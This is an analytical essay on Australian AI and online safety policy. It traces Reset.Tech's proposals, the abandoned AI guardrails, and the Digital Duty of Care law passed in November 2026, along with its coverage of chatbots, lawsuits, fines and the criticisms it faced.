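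The 2024 proposal would have classed the scanner as high-risk because of its use, whatever the source of its data. The developer would have had to test it, document its training data and complete a conformity assessment before selling it. The tests would presumably have compared results for men and women to catch a fault like Amazon's. The employer would have had to train someone to oversee the scanner, tell applicants that AI was involved and give them a way to challenge the result. Applicants would not have had a right to insist that a human make the decision from the start.

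These duties have had no prospect of becoming law since December 2025. Discrimination law still applies, but it relies on rejected applicants to suspect discrimination and complain. In its interim response, the government had warned that people might be unable to understand or question a decision by an opaque hiring system.

Privacy law offers a little more. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act must state in their privacy policies what kinds of substantially automated decisions they make that affect people's rights or interests, and what personal information they use. This would probably cover a scanner that rejects applicants by itself, but a general statement in a policy is much weaker than telling each applicant. The Parliament of Australia report cites an estimate that an average Australian would need 46 hours a month to read every privacy policy they encounter.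 The government is also considering a right to ask for meaningful information about automated decisions, but this is part of its work on government services and may not help someone rejected by a private employer.

### AI law abroad

Reset.Tech argued in 2023 that voluntary rules were out of step with practice abroad. That was right about the European Union, whose AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, bans some uses of AI and sets binding duties for high-risk systems. But an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in the National Law Review.

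Britain did much less to regulate AI than Reset.Tech expected. In February 2024 the government was still relying on existing regulators and voluntary measures, although it was considering binding requirements for developers of highly capable models. A new government announced in July 2024 that it would seek to legislate for the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. Canada's broad AI bill, proposed in 2022, lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025.

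These changes also weakened the Australian proposal. The department had modelled its AI Act option mainly on the Canadian bill and cited an American executive order as a precedent for disclosing training runs. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Australian companies selling AI in Europe would still have to meet European rules, but an Australian AI Act would no longer have had counterparts in Canada or at the US federal level.

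## The duty of care: Reset.Tech's 2024 proposal and the 2026 law

The government passed one broad law that covers some AI services, but it came from online safety policy, not the AI consultation. On 25 November 2026 Parliament approved a digital duty of care, which requires online services to prevent foreseeable serious harm to their users. Reset.Tech had argued for such a duty in 2024.

### Reset.Tech's model

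Reset.Tech did not invent the idea. It acknowledged in *A duty of care in Australia's Online Safety Act* (2024) that advocates had been asking for a duty since 2019, and the government had already told a review of the Act to consider one. The briefing drew on a roundtable of 21 experts from universities and civil society. Reset.Tech wanted five elements in the law:

1. An overarching duty of care, making platforms responsible for the safety of their systems before harm happens.
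2. Risk assessments covering all of a platform's systems, with a specific assessment of children's best interests.
3. Risk mitigation, meaning reasonable steps to reduce each risk the platform finds.
4. Transparency, through annual public reports, independent audits, searchable archives of advertisements and access to data for researchers.
5. Enforcement, including orders to change a system, penalties on the scale of platforms' global profits and, as a last resort, the power to turn a service off.

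Reset.Tech wanted to keep the eSafety Commissioner's power to order the removal of particular items, but thought this power was not enough on its own. Material is removed one item at a time, usually after people have already seen it. In its *Response to the statutory review of the Online Safety Act 2021* (2024), Reset.Tech cited an estimate that people post up to 34 million videos to TikTok every day, and it expected generative AI to add to the volume.

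Reset.Tech's research on eating disorders illustrates the difference. It had found that advertisers could pay to spread risky content, that recommendation systems amplified it, and that platforms often left it up after users reported it. The removal powers covered bullying, intimate images, abuse of adults and illegal material, so many of these posts would probably have fallen outside them. Under a duty of care, the platform would have to check whether its recommendations were pushing the posts to vulnerable people, and change the system if they were.

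The Act contained some system-wide rules, called the Basic Online Safety Expectations. The minister set them, and the Commissioner could demand information about what platforms were doing but could not make them take any particular step. Reset.Tech Australia complained that the Expectations left "reasonable steps" largely unspecified. The third element of its own proposal relies on the same phrase, so the proposal would have improved enforcement without making the rules more precise.

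The five parts depend on one another. Reset.Tech argued that if the law required risk assessments without a general duty, platforms would wait for the regulator, which has far fewer resources, to tell them what they had missed. Under a general duty, a platform could not defend itself by claiming it had not known about a reasonably foreseeable risk. Without transparency, outsiders cannot check the assessments. As an example, Reset.Tech cited documents from the whistleblower Arturo Béjar. They showed Meta knew that an eighth of Instagram users aged 13 to 15 had received an unwanted sexual advance within a week, but Meta had not given them a way to report it.

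Reset.Tech also insisted on one duty instead of several. Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 sets separate duties for illegal content, content harmful to children and, for the largest services, content harmful to adults. The British regulator Ofcom's consultation on its first codes, for illegal content alone, ran to more than 1,500 pages. Reset.Tech thought the larger problem was that a company chooses how its recommendation system works before it knows what people will post. Duties tied to types of content may therefore miss a design that is harmful whatever it displays, such as one that keeps children scrolling late at night.

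Reset.Tech published a longer policy guide in late 2024 and revised it in 2025 with help from lawyers. The revision, *5 Necessary Elements for Digital Platform Regulation Updated*, reworked the duty of care to address constitutional concerns and tighten the drafting. Australia's constitution gives the federal parliament a limited list of powers and implies a freedom of political communication, so a broad federal duty that affects speech could face a challenge on either ground.

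### What carried over from the AI submission

Reset.Tech Australia's distrust of industry-written rules changed little between 2023 and 2024. In June 2024 it again argued that voluntary and co-regulatory schemes protect people poorly, and cited the same 2022 report on children's codes. Its work in both years also covers risk assessment, transparency and children's best interests.

Reset.Tech's approach to risk changed more. In 2023 it wanted officials to write the criteria for each risk level. Its 2024 proposal would let platforms assess their own risks, subject to minimum requirements, audits and penalties, which is closer to the position of Weatherall and colleagues.

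Several of the AI proposals have no counterpart in the five elements. The 2024 proposal did not require platforms to show where their training data came from, or include a category of unacceptable risks. The power to turn off a service resembles the 2023 "terminal obligations", but it would have applied when a platform persistently failed to comply, whereas the 2023 obligations concerned humans losing control of an AI system. The 2024 duty would also have applied only to digital platforms, while the AI submission was about AI in general, in government as well as business.

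### From the review to Parliament

Delia Rickard, a former deputy chair of Australia's competition regulator, led the review of the Online Safety Act and delivered her report in October 2024. She recommended a duty on online services to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. In November the communications minister, Michelle Rowland, committed the government to legislating one. She called a duty of care "a proven, workable and flexible model" (The New Daily, 2024).

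Reset.Tech had made a submission to the review, but agreement between the two is weak evidence that it influenced the outcome, because many others wanted the same thing. Digital Rights Watch, which published *Response to the Online Safety Act Review* (2026), had also called for a duty of care, and the Greens say they campaigned for one for years. Zoe Daniel, an independent MP, introduced her own bill at the end of 2024, but it lapsed.

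A ban on social media accounts for under-16s took effect in December 2025, but the government did not formally respond to Rickard's review until 14 April 2026. The Australian Government's consultation paper, *A Digital Duty of Care for Australia* (2026), followed in May. It proposed that the duty cover every provider already within the Online Safety Act, from social media to messaging. In July the government presented the planned duty as part of a package on AI consumer safety, although the duty would apply to online services, not to AI as such.

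After that the process sped up. The government released a draft bill on 8 September, allowed two weeks for comments, and got an amended bill through the House of Representatives on 28 October. The opposition Coalition was against it, so the government needed the Greens in the Senate. The communications minister, by then Anika Wells, reached a deal with them the day before the final vote. Some of the most important provisions came late:

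| Issue | Earlier position | Law as passed |
|---|---|---|
| Services covered | All providers within the Online Safety Act (May paper) | Low-risk services excluded |
| Chatbots and children | Chatbots covered, but emotional dependence not listed as a harm (bill as introduced) | Emotional dependence listed as a harm |
| Compensation | No individual right to sue (original framework) | Individuals and groups can sue |
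| Maximum fine | A$109.2 million (bill as introduced) | A$109 million or up to 5% of global revenue |

### What the law requires

Services must provide a safe online environment in which users are "protected from seriously harmful material and conduct", in the words of the bill quoted by The Point's *What is the Digital Duty of Care, and will it work?* (2026) shortly before the Senate vote. Telecompaper's *Australia passes Digital Duty of Care legislation for online platforms* lists social media, games, apps and AI chatbots among the services covered. Wells gave the websites of a café and a bookkeeper as examples of low-risk services outside the law, but she also told small businesses that the government would work with them to adjust the setting.

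Smalley (2026) reported in *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms* that providers must assess their risks in writing every year and address major design changes that create new harms. The harms include threats of violence and rape. Users under 18 get extra protection from pornography and from material about suicide and eating disorders, and people will have to prove their age before viewing pornography.

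Some of the law's duties concern platform design, which Reset.Tech had worried the British approach would miss. According to Stan (2026), in *Australia passes online safety law letting users sue big tech*, platforms must assess addictive features such as endless scrolling and popularity meters. Social media companies must also offer an easily found switch to turn off algorithmic feeds. Reset.Tech had asked for an opt-out from recommendation algorithms in its 2023 AI submission, so this is one of its demands that became law through online safety legislation.

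The law is therefore a compromise between the two models Reset.Tech had compared. It has a single general duty and covers design, but it defines safety largely through lists of harmful material and conduct. Much of the argument over the bill was about those lists, as it had been in Britain.

Kate Chaney, an independent MP, proposed the chatbot rule, and the government accepted it after the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, voiced alarm about people who regard a chatbot as their best friend. The rule is narrower than some headlines suggested. It covers material or conduct that "simulates emotional intimacy" and also encourages "a child's dependence on it in place of human relationships", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Chatbot Emotional Intimacy Ban Bill Passes House* (2026), which reprinted the wording from the Guardian. A friendly homework tutor would probably not meet the second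 condition, while a companion app that urges a lonely teenager to confide only in it would probably meet both. Children may still use chatbots, according to Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions*.

The Greens' main gain was the right to sue. Tina Popa, a law lecturer quoted in *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation* (So, 2026), explained that the original framework aimed to prevent harm and gave people no dedicated way to seek compensation afterwards. Reset.Tech's five elements had included complaints to the regulator from individuals and consumer groups, but not private lawsuits. People will also be able to complain to a separate external body, which will be faster than going to court.

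The new maximum fine matters most for the largest companies. Five per cent of global revenue exceeds A$109 million for any company with revenue above about A$2.2 billion, and would be billions of dollars for the biggest platforms. Wells said the 5% rate sits between Canada's 3% and the European Union's 6%, and noted that European courts tend to impose only part of the maximum.

Parliament also strengthened the power to remove individual items. Under the September draft, *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), the Commissioner could step in 24 hours after a user complained to a platform about abusive material, instead of 48. If someone reposted the material within six months, even cropped or as a screenshot, the Commissioner could act without waiting for a new complaint to the platform. She could also order app stores and search engines to remove "nudify" apps, which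 use AI to make fake nude images of real people.

Under the draft, the removal powers would begin the day after the bill received royal assent, the formal step that makes it law, and the duty of care would begin about a year later. Stan also reported that the duty takes effect in a year, so services have until late 2027 to prepare.

The government would repeal the industry codes and standards when the duty starts. This would give Reset.Tech much of what it wanted, because companies would no longer draft those rules. But the repeal would also remove the search engine code and the Commissioner's own standard, which both deal with generative AI. Many of the services they cover should fall under the new duty, since it builds on the same Act. Those services would have a broader obligation but might lose the old rules' specific instructions, unless the Commissioner or the minister issues replacements.

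### What the law leaves out

A company that trains a model and runs its own chatbot has to meet the duty of care for that chatbot. A developer that only licenses its model to other businesses is probably not covered, because the duty applies to providers of online services. According to Dundas Lawyers, the Online Safety Act names app distributors and providers of social media, electronic services such as messaging, and internet services such as websites. A developer that offers its model for download from its own website might count as one of these. Otherwise, the duty would fall on the business that puts the model into an online product, although that business may know little about the model's training and have no way to change it.

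According to the report on the bill by the Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee (2026), the main provisions deal with harmful material, children, risk assessments, user controls, age checks, complaints, transparency, and access to data for research. None resembles the abandoned guardrail that would have required developers to test general-purpose models for dangerous abilities, and none deals with automated decisions about jobs, loans or welfare.

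The duty therefore probably doesn't cover an unfair rejection by a CV scanner, even though such a rejection can do serious harm. A job website is an online service and might have to protect its users from threats sent through its messaging system. But if its software ranks women unfairly, that remains a matter for discrimination and privacy law. The same applies when a bank uses AI to refuse a loan or an agency uses it to stop a payment.

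The duty may also be too narrow to cover many harms that platforms themselves cause. Reset.Tech had wanted risk assessments to cover elections, political freedoms and online scams. UTS (2026), a commentary from the University of Technology Sydney, found little in the September draft to suggest that the duty would cover electoral integrity, media freedom or fundamental rights, all of which the EU's Digital Services Act addresses. The draft focused instead on harmful content and conduct. The amendments reported since concerned children, compensation, penalties and hatred of women, so this criticism probably still applies.

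### The dispute over the law

The most persistent complaint from critics was that the duty was vague. Johnson and Ambrose (2026), writing for an American technology think tank, argued in *Comments to Australia's Senate Standing Committees on Environment and Communications* that the bill's broad definitions would make compliance difficult. The American government also objected to vague requirements, which it expected would push companies to overhaul their services to avoid liability. In its report, the Senate committee examined the clarity of the duty and the definitions of harm separately.

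Reset.Tech answered that precise rules go out of date. If a law lists prohibited content or behaviour, platforms can ignore a new danger until Parliament adds it to the list. Australia already has a broad duty of care in workplace safety. The comparison is fair, but employers can learn what that duty requires from decades of court decisions and official guidance. Online services will start without such a record, and private lawsuits will make early mistakes more expensive. Guidance from the Commissioner before the duty begins would answer much of the objection.

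The argument about lawful speech is harder to settle. The Coalition warned that the draft had weak safeguards for free speech and journalism and gave too much power to the communications minister (Liberal Party of Australia, *Coalition opposes Labor's digital duty of care bill it's current form*). The law firm Mallesons raised a possible chilling effect on expression in *Digital duty of care* (2026). A platform that leaves up harmful material may face a large fine, so it has a reason to remove borderline posts as well.

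In its May paper, the government had tried to deal with this by saying that the Commissioner would investigate single items under the duty only as evidence of a wider failure. But it also said that frequent harmful content might itself be evidence of a breach, which gives platforms a reason to keep the total down. The bill's exclusions were a better safeguard. The Senate committee discussed them under headings that included public health, public interest and religious material. How well the exclusions work will depend on whether platforms can recognise such material when they usually moderate very quickly and partly by machine.

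Albanese answered the free speech objection by pointing to the feed switch. He told Parliament that Australians would decide what they see "rather than someone in the United States deciding". This is a good answer to the American complaint about regulators forcing chronological feeds or opt-in recommendations on platforms, because a switch leaves the choice to each user. It does not address the removal of lawful posts, since a user cannot choose to see a post the platform has taken down.

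Privacy was disputed too. Johnson and Ambrose thought the regulator's powers threatened encryption, which keeps a messaging company from reading its users' messages. Age checks also affect privacy because adults may have to hand over personal information to reach lawful material. The final deal added privacy safeguards, but any age check still requires someone to handle evidence of a person's age.

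The law will also cost companies money. *Digital duty of care*, by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, described the duty as another layer of growing regulation. Excluding low-risk services should spare many small businesses, and repealing the codes will remove some duplication. Less than a month before the government agreed to a right to sue, Johnson and Ambrose also warned that such a right would lead to frivolous lawsuits. Popa disagreed, arguing that fines alone may not change the behaviour of the largest companies. Individual claims will probably be hard to win, because a person who developed an eating disorder, for example, may struggle to prove that a platform's design caused it. Group claims could matter more, because many users can share the cost of getting that evidence.
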